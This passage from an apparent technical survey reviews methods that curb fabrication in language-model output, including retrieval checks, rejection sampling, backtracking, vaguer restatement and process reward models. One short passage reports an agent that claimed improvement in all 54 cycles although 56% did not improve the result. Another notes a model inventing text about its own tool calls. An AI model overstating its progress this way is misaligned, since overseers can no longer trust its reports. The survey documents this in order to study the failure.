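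An error in the draft can make the search query misleading. If the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, searching for that sentence may return pages that do not mention the University of Delaware, where he studied. FLARE therefore removes the low-probability tokens from the query or has a model turn them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

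The researchers tested FLARE on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia articles. The model's answers exactly matched the reference answers on 28.2% of questions without retrieval, 39.4% with one search at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. Much of the gain came from searching for what the model was about to write. When the system ran a search for every sentence, it scored 48.8% using a draft of the next sentence as the query and 39.0% using the previous sentence.

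FLARE does not check whether the rewritten sentence agrees with the evidence, and it accepts confident fabrications without a search. It also does not save many searches, since it usually worked well when it searched for 40% to 80% of sentences. It brought no significant gains on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions that call for detailed answers. Retrieval at the start did not help much on ELI5 either.

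*Self-RAG* (2023) trains the writing model to judge the evidence as well. As it writes, the model adds labels to the text that indicate whether to search, whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the new segment fully, partly or not at all, and how useful the response is. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) explains that a separate critic model first adds these labels to more than 150,000 training examples. The writing model learns to produce the labels itself, so it does not need the critic after training. When it answers a query, it considers up to ten passages and uses its labels to choose among alternative segments.

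In the biography results that Kang and colleagues collected, Self-RAG scored only slightly higher than plain retrieval, at 81.2% against 79.4% with Llama 2 7B and 80.2% against 79.9% with the 13B version. This may be because the model still evaluates its own text, even though the evidence comes from outside. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of a commercial agent, reports results suggesting that a model evaluating its own work does worse than an independent observer, even when it has external signals.

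### CheckRLM: correcting facts inside a chain of reasoning

In *CheckRLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply evidence checks to the long reasoning that newer models write before answering. They check one paragraph at a time because they found that checking each token or sentence would interrupt the reasoning too often. A second model extracts the factual claims that bear on the question. The system then searches for documents about the question and about each claim, taking three documents per search. The second model corrects any errors with as few changes as possible, or leaves the paragraph unchanged if the documents are irrelevant. The reasoning model then continues from that paragraph.

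One question was when the director of the film *Slap Her... She's French* was born. The reasoning model first guessed that the film was from the 1980s and that the director was someone like David Zucker. The checker changed this to 2002 and Melanie Mayron. The model then gave Mayron's birth date as 21 July 1968, and a new search corrected it to 20 October 1952, the right answer.

When the same system checked only after the reasoning was complete, it answered this question incorrectly, with 1965. The draft named Jim Abrahams as the director and gave his birth date, so the searches found the right director but not her birth date. Checking during the reasoning stopped the error from spreading, and the first correction also led to the right search. A second round of searching after the draft might have found the date too.

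The next table shows the average of two measures, exact matches and word overlap with the correct answer, across five sets of questions. The reasoning model was QwQ-32B in every row. The trained checker's score is an average calculated from the paper's separate results.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning without retrieval | 21.8 |
| FLARE | 25.2 |
| Self-RAG | 29.9 |
| One search at the start | 31.6 |
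| CheckRLM, Qwen2.5-14B as checker | 40.5 |
| Search-o1, which lets the model search while reasoning | 41.5 |
| CheckRLM, Qwen2.5-14B trained for checking | 42.6 |
| CheckRLM, Llama 3.3 70B as checker | 45.4 |

CheckRLM's lead over Search-o1 depends on the checker. With an untrained 14B checker, CheckRLM scored slightly lower than Search-o1, and its best result used a checker more than twice the size of the reasoning model. A larger checker may find more errors, but it may also add knowledge of its own. In the film example, the checker supplied the director's name before the reasoning model had chosen one.

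With the 70B checker, checking during the reasoning gave a word-overlap score of 73.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, against 60.2 for checking afterwards. The gap was much smaller on SimpleQA (40.0 against 38.3), where most questions need only one fact. This fits the idea that early correction matters most when later steps build on earlier ones. But the gap was also small on IIRC (33.1 against 32.2), even though its questions combine information from several articles.

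### Outside evidence in agent loops

Agents act, judge the result and try again in a loop, so a lenient checker can let them continue for a long time without progress. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, an agent worked on an open-ended task whose success depended on simulated users that it could not inspect. It claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them did not improve the result or made it worse.

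A strong judge that read the full text of the work and every change also did badly. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. The same judge made no false acceptances on a task where the work itself contained everything needed to judge it. This was a small pilot, but it illustrates that a better judge cannot make up for missing evidence.

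Marin (2026), in *Design Loops, Not Prompts*, tested a similar contrast on factual questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 120 questions from memory, and GPT-5.5 graded the answers. Fabrications appeared in 40.0% of answers without checking and 43.3% after self-critique. In a third setup, the system compared each answer with a source text, using numerical representations of their meaning. If the answer seemed too far from the source, the system gave Claude the source and asked for a rewrite. With this check, 19.2% of answers contained fabrications.

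Only the third version could use the source, so the test does not show that its checking method is better than self-critique with the same information. Giving the model the source at the start, without any loop, lowered the share to 5.8%. The check measures agreement with a source, not truth, and it performed close to chance on a test of truthfulness. Marin reports that an early run with another model did not show the same gain.

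Evidence can also come from running programs or inspecting files. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compared ways of judging success on 445 records of finished agent runs. A system that carried out checks and kept the evidence was more accurate than the best tested model that only assigned scores. *Vestrum* (2026) reports more mixed results from its development. Having an agent grade its finished work against each requirement improved results on two tasks but caused new failures elsewhere. It also cost 1.9 times as much, and the developers dropped it. For another set of tasks, they kept a check that compares the agent's notes with source extracts, but they had not retested the main alternative.

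### How checks with retrieval fail

Retrieved documents can lower accuracy when they are irrelevant or misleading. On TriviaQA, adding the supplied documents to the prompt reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 71.3%. With EVER's checks added, the model declined to answer 5.3% of the questions and got 82.3% of the rest right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes corrective RAG, which grades the documents before the model uses them. This method removes irrelevant sentences from useful documents and searches the web if no document is clearly suitable.

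Deliberately false sources are harder to handle. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), seven models, including GPT-5, recognised misinformation well until researchers supplied fabricated evidence for it. In the hardest setting, their accuracy fell by between 43.8% and 82.5% relative to their accuracy without it. EVER has no defence against this either, because it only checks whether a reference supports the claim.

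A model can also ignore good evidence. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments on conflicts between a model's memory and supplied text. In one, researchers swapped one name for another in a passage, and models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In the other, the false passages were fluent and coherent, and models followed them 96% of the time. Whether a model follows a passage can therefore depend more on how convincing it sounds than on whether it is true.

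*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) finds that supplied text is least persuasive to models on facts that change over time, such as who holds an office. This is a serious weakness for a checker, because models most need current evidence for these facts. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) finds that fact-checking accuracy depends both on whether the model has the evidence and on how that evidence is organised in the prompt.

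Some checkers judge a text more by its coherence than by whether the source supports it. To address this, *MARCH* (2026) gives the writer and the checker different information and trains them with a penalty whenever the writer's claims disagree with the checker's reading of the documents. Simple matching against the source is not enough to replace that reading. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a checker that looked for exact, approximate and arithmetic matches had an AUROC of 67% on text written from structured records and only about 57% on summaries and answers in free text.

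Needless searches take time and can also reduce accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need everyday knowledge, FLARE's accuracy fell once it searched for more than half of the sentences, probably because the extra documents distracted the model. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) finds that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but lowered the models' accuracy at declining unanswerable ones by 12.8%. Poor search results also led the models to search more.

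Even an accurate report that a search found nothing can mislead the reasoning model. Xu and colleagues tried correcting errors in the reasoning and also adding summaries of the retrieved documents to it. When a search failed, the summary often said that the documents contained nothing useful, and the model sometimes treated the question as unanswerable and stopped. CheckRLM therefore leaves the paragraph unchanged when a search finds nothing relevant, which keeps the reasoning going but lets unsupported claims through without a warning.

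## What to do with a chunk that fails: rewrite, resample, go back or stop

The best response to a rejected chunk depends on why it is false. If the model can produce the correct fact but happened to write something else, a new draft may be right. If the opening of a sentence requires a detail the model can't supply, the system has to go back and change the opening. If the model has no more correct facts to add, every new draft will be another guess, so it should stop or be less specific. A checker that only accepts or rejects chunks doesn't show which case applies, so some systems combine several responses.

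### Rewriting and resampling in SHARS

Li, Channing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, combine rewriting, resampling and stopping in a method called SHARS. It can use any detector of fabrications, and the version they tested needs no outside evidence. Papernotes, in a summary with the same title, describes the procedure. The model writes one sentence at a time, and a detector called HalluSE judges each one:

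1. It splits the sentence into claims and pairs each claim with the person or thing it is about.
2. It writes several questions about each claim, worded so that the expected answer is clear.
3. It samples several answers to each question, with an instruction to give every valid answer.
4. It computes the semantic entropy of the answers to each question and takes the average. If the average exceeds a threshold, the claim counts as a fabrication.

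The pairing in step 1 prevents questions that don't specify whom they are about. The instruction in step 3 addresses a weakness that Bouchard and colleagues found in question-based methods, where questions about a person with several professions can get different but correct answers. In a test on biographies with Qwen3-32B, HalluSE had an AUROC of 72.9%, compared with 66.2% for ordinary semantic entropy.

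SHARS keeps a sentence if all its claims pass and discards it if they all fail. If only some pass, the model writes a new sentence from those claims. Suppose the model writes "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born in Kansas in 1899" and answers consistently about her nationality, profession and birthplace. Of ten answers about her birth year, four give 1897, three give 1898 and three give 1899. The semantic entropy of these answers is 1.09, which is above a threshold of 1, so the year fails. The model receives the three claims that passed and writes "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born in Kansas." Small and medium-sized models did better when given the claims that passed than when asked to delete the failed parts of the original sentence.

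When SHARS rejects a sentence, it temporarily leaves that sentence in the model's context and has the model continue after it, whereas Once-More lowers the probability of the rejected tokens. The model has already made the rejected point, so it tends to move on to another. SHARS leaves the rejected sentence out of the finished text. It also hides the sentence from the detector, because the false claim could influence the sampled answers.

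Generation stops when the model finishes the text, reaches the token limit or produces a set number of consecutive sentences in which every claim fails. Stopping because of failed sentences leaves the user with a shorter text, or with no answer if the failures come at the start.

Papernotes gives these results for biographies by Qwen3-32B. Self-Endorse is an earlier method that checks a model's claims for consistency. The two SHARS rows show one setting that favours more information and one that favours higher precision.

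| Method | Requests answered | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, more information | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
| SHARS, higher precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

Both settings at least halved the number of unsupported facts and increased the number of supported ones. SHARS keeps writing after a rejection, which gives it more chances to produce supported facts, whereas checks that only delete text cannot increase their number.

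Refusals account for only part of the higher precision. Even if the unchecked biographies were entirely false for every request that SHARS declined, leaving those requests out would raise the unchecked precision only from 52.4% to about 56% for the first setting and 63% for the second, still well below what SHARS achieved.

Token entropy is a poor signal of factual errors in long texts, but a simpler detector based on it still gave a precision of 70.1%. The rest of the procedure therefore seems to matter a lot, although a strict threshold can also raise precision by making the system refuse more requests. Adding SHARS to a model trained with FactAlign, a method for making models more factual, raised its precision from 53.1% to 80.6%.

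Another test removed the rewriting step, so that SHARS discarded every sentence containing a failed claim. The share of requests answered fell from 91.8% to 54.4%, while precision rose from 69.4% to 73.5%. To see why so many answers disappear, suppose a sentence has four claims, each with an independent 75% chance of passing. All four pass only 32% of the time, so five sentences in a row would fail 15% of the time. With rewriting, a sentence fails only if all four claims do, which happens 0.4% of the time, so five failures in a row would almost never occur.

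In the same test, continuing past the rejected sentence gave a precision of 69.4%. Generating another version from the same starting point gave 64.8%, though the model answered slightly more requests (95.6%). This fits the idea that a model that lacks a fact does better to write about something else than to try again.

SHARS works best on sentences that mix facts with guesses. It relies on the model's uncertainty, so it will keep a false claim that the model repeats in every sample. If the model has no information about a subject, SHARS can only decline to answer.

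### Going back to before the error

Sometimes a new ending can't fix a sentence, because its opening requires information that is not available. *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a short text by someone who lives with a dog and doesn't say where. A model summarising the text writes "I live" and then gives "in" a higher probability than "with". After "I live in", the sentence needs a place, and any place the model names would be made up. Resampling the last word would only replace one invented place, such as New York, with another, such as Munich.

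Their method, CoBa, watches for the point where the model runs out of good continuations. In tests with Flan-T5 XL, a model from Google, the first token of a fabricated passage had an average probability of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for other tokens. CoBa therefore works as follows:

1. The model proposes a token. If its probability is at least 0.2, CoBa accepts it and moves on.
2. If the probability is lower, CoBa looks for another token that passes and that it has not already ruled out at this position.
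3. If there is none, CoBa deletes the previous token, rules it out at that position and looks for an alternative there.
4. It continues backwards in this way until it finds a token that passes, then resumes writing.

In the example, no place name reaches 0.2, so CoBa deletes "in" and tries "with". The model can then write "I live with my dog", which the text supports.

The search could go on for a very long time, so CoBa limits it to ten times as many steps as the maximum number of tokens in the summary. If it reaches that limit, it turns off the checks and writes the summary in the ordinary way. With moderate thresholds, fewer than 3% of summaries reached the limit, but these are presumably among the hardest cases.

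A second version of CoBa also rejects a token if its meaning is too far from every word in the source. The table shows AlignScore, a learned measure of how well the source supports a summary, for Flan-T5 XL on three collections of news articles. The unchecked model always picked the most likely token.

| Method | Newsroom | XSUM | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 0.765 | 0.723 | 0.840 |
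| CoBa, probability only | 0.821 | 0.752 | 0.869 |
| CoBa, probability and distance | 0.865 | 0.791 | 0.884 |

The gains were larger when the unchecked model chose tokens at random according to their probabilities. On Newsroom, the score then rose from 0.636 to 0.857. For LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, the score rose only from 0.701 to 0.729 on Newsroom and by less than 0.01 on the other two collections.

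In one example, the unchecked model attributed a review of the film *Looper* to John Sutter, a name that does not appear in the article. CoBa instead correctly named the film's director, Rian Johnson. In another, the distance check removed "United" from the name of the football club Scunthorpe United because the article only called it Scunthorpe, even though the longer name was correct. CoBa therefore tends to keep the text close to the source, which is useful in a summary but would be too restrictive in an article that draws on the model's general knowledge.

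Token probability also works better in summaries than in biographies written from memory. The source usually makes one continuation much more likely than the others, so a low probability is more informative. A false alarm does less harm because CoBa can often make the same point in other words.

Liu and colleagues tested short summaries, but longer texts can have the same problem. A paragraph that begins "She won three major awards" commits the model to naming three. If the model can correctly name only two, resampling the sentence about the third will not help. The system has to go back and change "three major awards" to something it can support. Rollback suits errors like this, where an earlier sentence is not itself false but leads to a false one.

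### Repairing a fragment in place

*Token-Guard* tries to avoid rewriting text that was good. It scores each candidate token by

token score = 0.6 × similarity to the accepted text + 0.4 × probability

and drops tokens that score below 0.4. The similarity compares the model's internal state at the new token with its average state over the tokens accepted so far. Consecutive tokens that pass form a fragment, which gets its own score. The token scores make up half of it, smoothness from one token to the next makes up 30%, and similarity to the user's input makes up 20%.

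*Token-Guard* keeps fragments that score above 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. For a fragment in between, it has the model rewrite the weakest token and its two neighbours, up to three times, without changing later fragments. It then assembles the surviving fragments into several possible answers and scores each for factual support and logical flow. If none is good enough after two rounds, it returns "cannot answer".

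Rewriting part of a chunk is a middle option between accepting and rejecting it, and it suits a wrong word in an otherwise sound passage. It is riskier when later text depends on the word. If a passage calculates a distance using 80 km/h and the system corrects only the speed to 60, the distance will still be wrong.

The token score also depends heavily on similarity. A token with a similarity of 0.7 passes even if its probability is almost zero, because 0.6 × 0.7 is already 0.42. A wrong birthplace may resemble the surrounding text as closely as the right one.

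The tests used questions about supplied passages, and the score measured how many words each answer shared with a reference answer. Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 28.3 to 51.0, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 44.3 to 54.0. In one passage, the American footballer Frank Gore ran for 148 yards in the first half and scored on a 61-yard run. The question was how many yards he scored. Other methods answered 148 or that the passage didn't give enough information, while *Token-Guard* answered 61.

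Only part of the gain came from scoring fragments. On two of the datasets, the full system averaged 56.2. The average fell to 49.7 without fragment scores, 43.9 without the system's special prompt, and 37.3 without token scores. The prompt tells the model to rely on the passage and use a fixed answer format. A fixed format can improve word overlap without making an answer more accurate, so these results do not show how much *Token-Guard* would reduce fabrication in a long article.

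### Stopping, choosing and asking

Spataru and colleagues compared three other responses on the same task, writing biographies with Llama 2 70B. Their results show how many true facts each response loses.

They used two kinds of rule to stop the text early. One ended the text as soon as the end-of-text token was among the model's five or ten most likely next tokens. The other used the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT to give each sentence an inconsistency score, and ended the text before the first sentence whose score exceeded the opening sentence's by more than a set percentage. With an opening score of 0.20 and a limit of 30%, for example, the text would end before the first sentence that scored above 0.26.

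In one method, the system wrote five versions of each sentence and kept the most consistent one that had not already appeared. In the last, the model could send questions to Atlas, a question-answering system with access to documents.

The numbers of true and false facts in the table are approximate because they come from multiplying the average number of facts by precision.

| Method | Facts | Precision | True facts | False facts |
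|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 43.9 | 44.6% | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| Stop when the end token is in the top 5 | 14.5 | 58.0% | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Stop when the end token is in the top 10 | 5.4 | 70.3% | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Stop when inconsistency rises by 70% | 17.7 | 64.8% | 11.4 | 6.2 |
| Stop when inconsistency rises by 30% | 9.7 | 70.2% | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| Best of five | 40.2 | 53.3% | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| Best of five, stop at 70% | 22.8 | 63.7% | 14.5 | 8.3 |
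| One question to Atlas | 42.3 | 43.9% | 18.6 | 23.7 |
| Unlimited questions to Atlas | 19.4 | 54.4% | 10.5 | 8.8 |
| Stop at the ideal point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 8.2 | 1.8 |

Stopping raised precision the most. With the 30% limit, it removed 88% of the false facts but also 65% of the true ones. The ideal stopping point was the drift point, which a real system cannot find without the correct label for every fact. Even stopping there removed 58% of the true facts along with 92% of the false ones, because true and false facts are too mixed together in these biographies for any single cut to separate them.

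A stricter limit can remove more true facts than false ones. Lowering it from 70% to 30% raised precision by more than five points, but removed about 4.6 true facts and 3.3 false ones. This is worthwhile only if a false fact does more harm than a true one does good. Spataru and colleagues recommend early stopping for such cases and give false medical advice as an example.

Choosing the best of five versions slightly increased the number of true facts and removed about 5.5 false ones. It can pick out a true fact that the model writes in only some of the versions. But it must keep one version even when all five are false, which explains why almost 19 false facts remained. Combining it with the 70% limit lost about one true fact for every three false ones removed, a better ratio than stopping alone.

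The researchers also had the model write 5,000 Wikipedia-style articles on many topics. Choosing between drafts brought the text closer to the real article on all four measures. Stopping when the end token was among the five most likely next tokens improved two measures but worsened the other two, which count matching facts.

Early stopping probably helps newer models less. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o, ending a biography after 100 words instead of about 500 would raise precision by four percentage points but discard most of the article.

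Asking Atlas was the least successful response. A single question did not improve precision. Unlimited questions raised it by ten points, but the texts became much shorter and 54 of the 500 had no facts. The 70% stopping rule left about as many facts as unlimited questions did, with precision ten points higher.

Spataru and colleagues found several reasons for this. Atlas sometimes gave wrong answers, which the model handled badly. The model also could not tell when it needed help, and asked questions whenever it was convenient. It had learned to use Atlas from a single example in the prompt, and adding more examples, including some in which the model ignored Atlas's answer, made the results worse. After finishing a biography, the model sometimes went on to invent text about its calls to Atlas.

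The biographies that improved most contained a simple question for almost every fact. EVER, which raised precision far more, also generates questions about every sentence, but as a fixed step instead of only when the model chooses to. Outside evidence can help correct errors caused by missing knowledge, but the system needs a reliable rule for when to look something up and what to do with the answer.

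### Replacing a doubtful detail with a vaguer one

SHARS removed Amelia Earhart's birth year because the model wavered between 1897, 1898 and 1899. Yet all three answers agree that she was born in the late 1890s, and saying so would have been true and useful. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, call this kind of replacement selective abstraction. Their procedure has four stages:

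1. The model writes a complete response.
2. It splits the response into atomic facts.
3. It states its confidence in each fact. For every fact below a threshold, it writes a series of increasingly vague versions and states its confidence in each. The system picks the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the fact if none qualifies.
4. The model combines the chosen versions into a new text.

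Suppose the threshold is 85%. The model is 35% confident that Earhart was born in 1899, 92% confident that she was born in the late 1890s and 98% confident that she was born in the 19th century. The system picks the late 1890s.

Goren and colleagues give the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which in February 2023 credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim was off by almost two decades, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after the mistake drew attention. Bard could have avoided the error by writing only that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets.

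To measure how much information a vaguer claim keeps, the researchers count how many things it could apply to:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the birthplace removes all of it. The measure doesn't account for how useful a detail is to the reader, and Wikidata covers only some of the world's people.

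The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on biographies and on LongFact. They varied the threshold and plotted the share of unsupported claims against the share of information kept. A smaller area under this curve means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of information. Selective abstraction reduced the area by an average of 20.7% on biographies and 13.2% on LongFact, compared with deleting doubtful claims. The largest reduction was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2's biographies.

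Selective abstraction also did better than Chain-of-Verification. At the same level of information, its share of unsupported claims was on average 15.6 percentage points lower on biographies and 20.6 points lower on LongFact. Applying selective abstraction as a separate step after the first draft also worked better than telling the model from the start to write only at a level of detail it was sure of. That instruction left the share of unsupported claims 12.0 points higher on biographies and 9.6 points higher on LongFact.

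In the closest competing method, the model revised each doubtful claim freely, without first writing a series of vaguer versions. Selective abstraction reduced the area by a further 7.1% on biographies and 8.3% on LongFact compared with that method. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from treating each claim separately, which both methods do.

The method relies on the model's stated confidence. Qin and colleagues found that this was little better than guessing for Llama 3 8B, but Goren and colleagues found that it worked better than token probabilities. The second study used newer models that reason before answering, which may explain the difference.

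The operator can also set the threshold by choosing a target error rate. The system runs on a sample of requests with known answers and finds the threshold that would have met the target. In repeated tests that used 30% of the requests as the sample, the average error rate on the rest was close to the target.

Vaguer wording works for claims that are roughly right, such as a date that is off by two years. It helps less with events that never happened. If a model generates a false claim that a writer won a Pulitzer Prize, changing it to "won a literary award" may leave it just as false, so the only safe fix is to remove the award.

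Goren and colleagues apply the procedure to a finished response, but stages 2 to 4 could also run on each chunk. The next chunk would then build on "the late 1890s" instead of a false year. A calculation would not benefit in the same way, because its next step usually needs an exact number.

### Keeping doubtful claims out of the answer

A model that reasons before answering can also keep a doubtful step in its reasoning, which users need not see, and leave it out of the answer. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a model to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable ones, a method they call calibration-aware generation. This lets the model explore an idea without presenting it as fact.

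To create the training data, the researchers had a model reason about and answer 5,000 questions. An automatic checker split each reasoning step into claims, searched the web for evidence, and labelled the step according to the share of its claims that were supported. GPT-5 then revised the answer to remove or soften anything that came from unreliable steps, without adding information. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the revisions raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%.

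The model learned from these examples to write the labels and the more cautious answer itself. After training, it does not need a search engine. Two smaller models also had a second round of training, in which a stronger model guided them on their own answers.

The main measure, VeriScore, rewards an answer for being both accurate and complete. It combines precision, P, with a completeness score, R, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected for that kind of question, up to a maximum of 1:

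VeriScore = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Suppose the expected number is 20 and an answer makes 24 claims, 18 of them supported. Its score is 0.82. Removing four false claims and two true ones raises the score to 0.84. Cutting the original answer to ten claims, all supported, lowers the score to 0.67.

The table shows average scores, multiplied by 100, on five sets of questions. The "abstention" column is for models trained to decline when they are likely to be wrong. The next column is for models trained by reinforcement learning with VeriScore as the reward.

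| Model | Original | Abstention | Trained on VeriScore | Calibration-aware | With second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 59.9 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 68.0 | 71.8 | – |

The gains were largest on biographies, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 48.2 to 61.1 and Qwen3-14B from 43.5 to 54.7. On Factory, another question set, Qwen3-14B gained only 2.3 points. Abstention scored low partly because the measure gives zero to any answer without supported claims, even when declining was right. But the low scores also show how much useful information a model can lose when it has to answer in full or not at all.

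Calibration-aware generation suits answers in which the good claims don't depend on the doubtful ones. If the model reasons from a false premise that it has labelled unreliable, a later step may still look reliable and carry the error into the answer. Leaving out the premise would then hide the source of the mistake without correcting the conclusion.

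## Checking the steps of reasoning and long tasks

A step of reasoning is often easier to check than a sentence of prose, because the checker only has to decide whether it follows from the earlier steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives a problem in which the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator and the fraction equals 2/5. A model calls the numerator x, writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and rearranges this to 5x = 6x − 14. A checker can judge the rearrangement from the previous lines alone, whereas checking where Michael Bloomberg was born requires a fact from outside the text.

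In a formal proof, each line can also cite the lines it depends on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a short proof that A implies (B implies A). Line 1 assumes A, line 2 assumes B, line 3 repeats A, citing line 1, and line 4 concludes from lines 2 and 3 that B implies A. A program can check such a proof exactly. But models mostly reason in ordinary language, so the checker usually has to be another model.

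That checker needs a rule for steps that follow correctly from a mistake. *PRISM* (2026) uses a prompt that scores a correct step +1, a correct step that adds nothing 0, and a wrong or unverifiable step −1. Any later step that depends on a wrong one also gets −1. For example, if a model misreads a train's speed and then multiplies correctly using that speed, both steps get −1.

### Process reward models

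A process reward model estimates how likely each step is to be correct, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the whole solution. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two on school mathematics problems and found little difference in final accuracy. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and far more labels, and most later work builds on theirs.

For "Let's Verify Step by Step", paid labellers read solutions by a version of GPT-4 one step at a time. They marked a step positive if it was correct, easy to verify and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They knew the final answer but had no worked solution, and they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

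Most of these solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, so the model had scored at least one step wrongly in each of those. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

The researchers scored each solution by multiplying the process reward model's estimates of the probability that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of about 0.90, and lowering one step to 0.20 reduces the score to about 0.18. The researchers sampled up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and chose the one with the highest score, which was correct for 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8%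 for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

Lightman and colleagues think that step labels work better because they show where a solution went wrong. An outcome label shows only that the solution is wrong, so the reward model has to infer where the error is. The two large models they compared had different training data, but step labels also gave better results when they trained smaller models on identical solutions.

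### Labels without people

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers generate labels by sampling instead. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the usual method. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reach the known answer is the estimate of that step's quality. OmegaPRM finds the first error by binary search. For a wrong solution with 16 steps, it tests the middle step first and then keeps halving the part that must contain the error, so it needs about four tests instead of 16.

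The weakness of this method is that it measures whether a model can still reach the answer, which is different from whether the step is correct. A model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared reward models trained on three kinds of labels. One of their tests was ProcessBench, which asks for the first wrong step in a solution or a verdict that there is none. Its score combines the share of errors located, e, with the share of correct solutions passed, c:

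score = 2ec ÷ (e + c)

The table gives the average score over four problem sets, along with e and c for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The last column shows accuracy when each reward model chose the best of eight solutions.

| Source of labels | Solutions | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions passed, Omni-MATH | Average ProcessBench score | Best-of-eight accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
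| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A 72B model as judge | 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels gave by far the best results at finding errors, using less than a third of the data. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on sampled completions rejected nearly half of the correct solutions but located only one error in eight.

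The order reverses when choosing solutions, although the differences are small and a simple majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. Best-of-eight accuracy counts only final answers, and models often reach the right answer through a flawed step, so a reward model isn't penalised for overlooking the flaw. In four publicly available reward models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were mostly scoring the answer. Anyone choosing a checker to use during generation should therefore look at how well it locates errors.

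Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the solutions on which the sampled completions and the judge agreed about where the error was. This left about 40% of the data. Their final models, trained with this filter, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench at 7 billion parameters and 78.3 at 72 billion. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that they only prompted to check the steps, scored 87.9.

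Sampling also works less well as the completing model improves. *Athena* (2025) used a small reasoning model to finish the solutions, and the model recovered from so many mistakes that more than 98% of steps were labelled correct. A reward model can learn little about errors from such labels.

### Verifiers that reason before scoring

The strong result of o1-mini suggests another kind of checker, one that works through each step in writing before giving its verdict. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained such a checker, ThinkPRM, with very few labels. They had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write critiques of solutions from PRM800K, and kept 1,000 critiques whose verdicts matched the human label on every step, covering about 8,000 step labels. They then trained other reasoning models on these critiques.

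In one example, a solution gives 40 as the surface area of a 4 × 2 × 2 block with a 1 × 1 × 1 cube cut from its corner. ThinkPRM recalculates the original block's area as 40. It then works out that the cut removes three 1 × 1 squares of surface and exposes three new ones, leaving the area unchanged, and accepts the answer. A conventional process reward model would return only a number for each step.

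Training was necessary because untrained reasoning models were unreliable judges. Some tried to solve the problem themselves, looped until they ran out of tokens, or gave no usable verdict. Changing a few words of the instructions could move the score by 3 to 4 points.

ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than a conventional reward model built on the same base model and trained on all 712,000 step labels. When the two models were used to select solutions in subjects outside their training data, ThinkPRM led by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 on programming.

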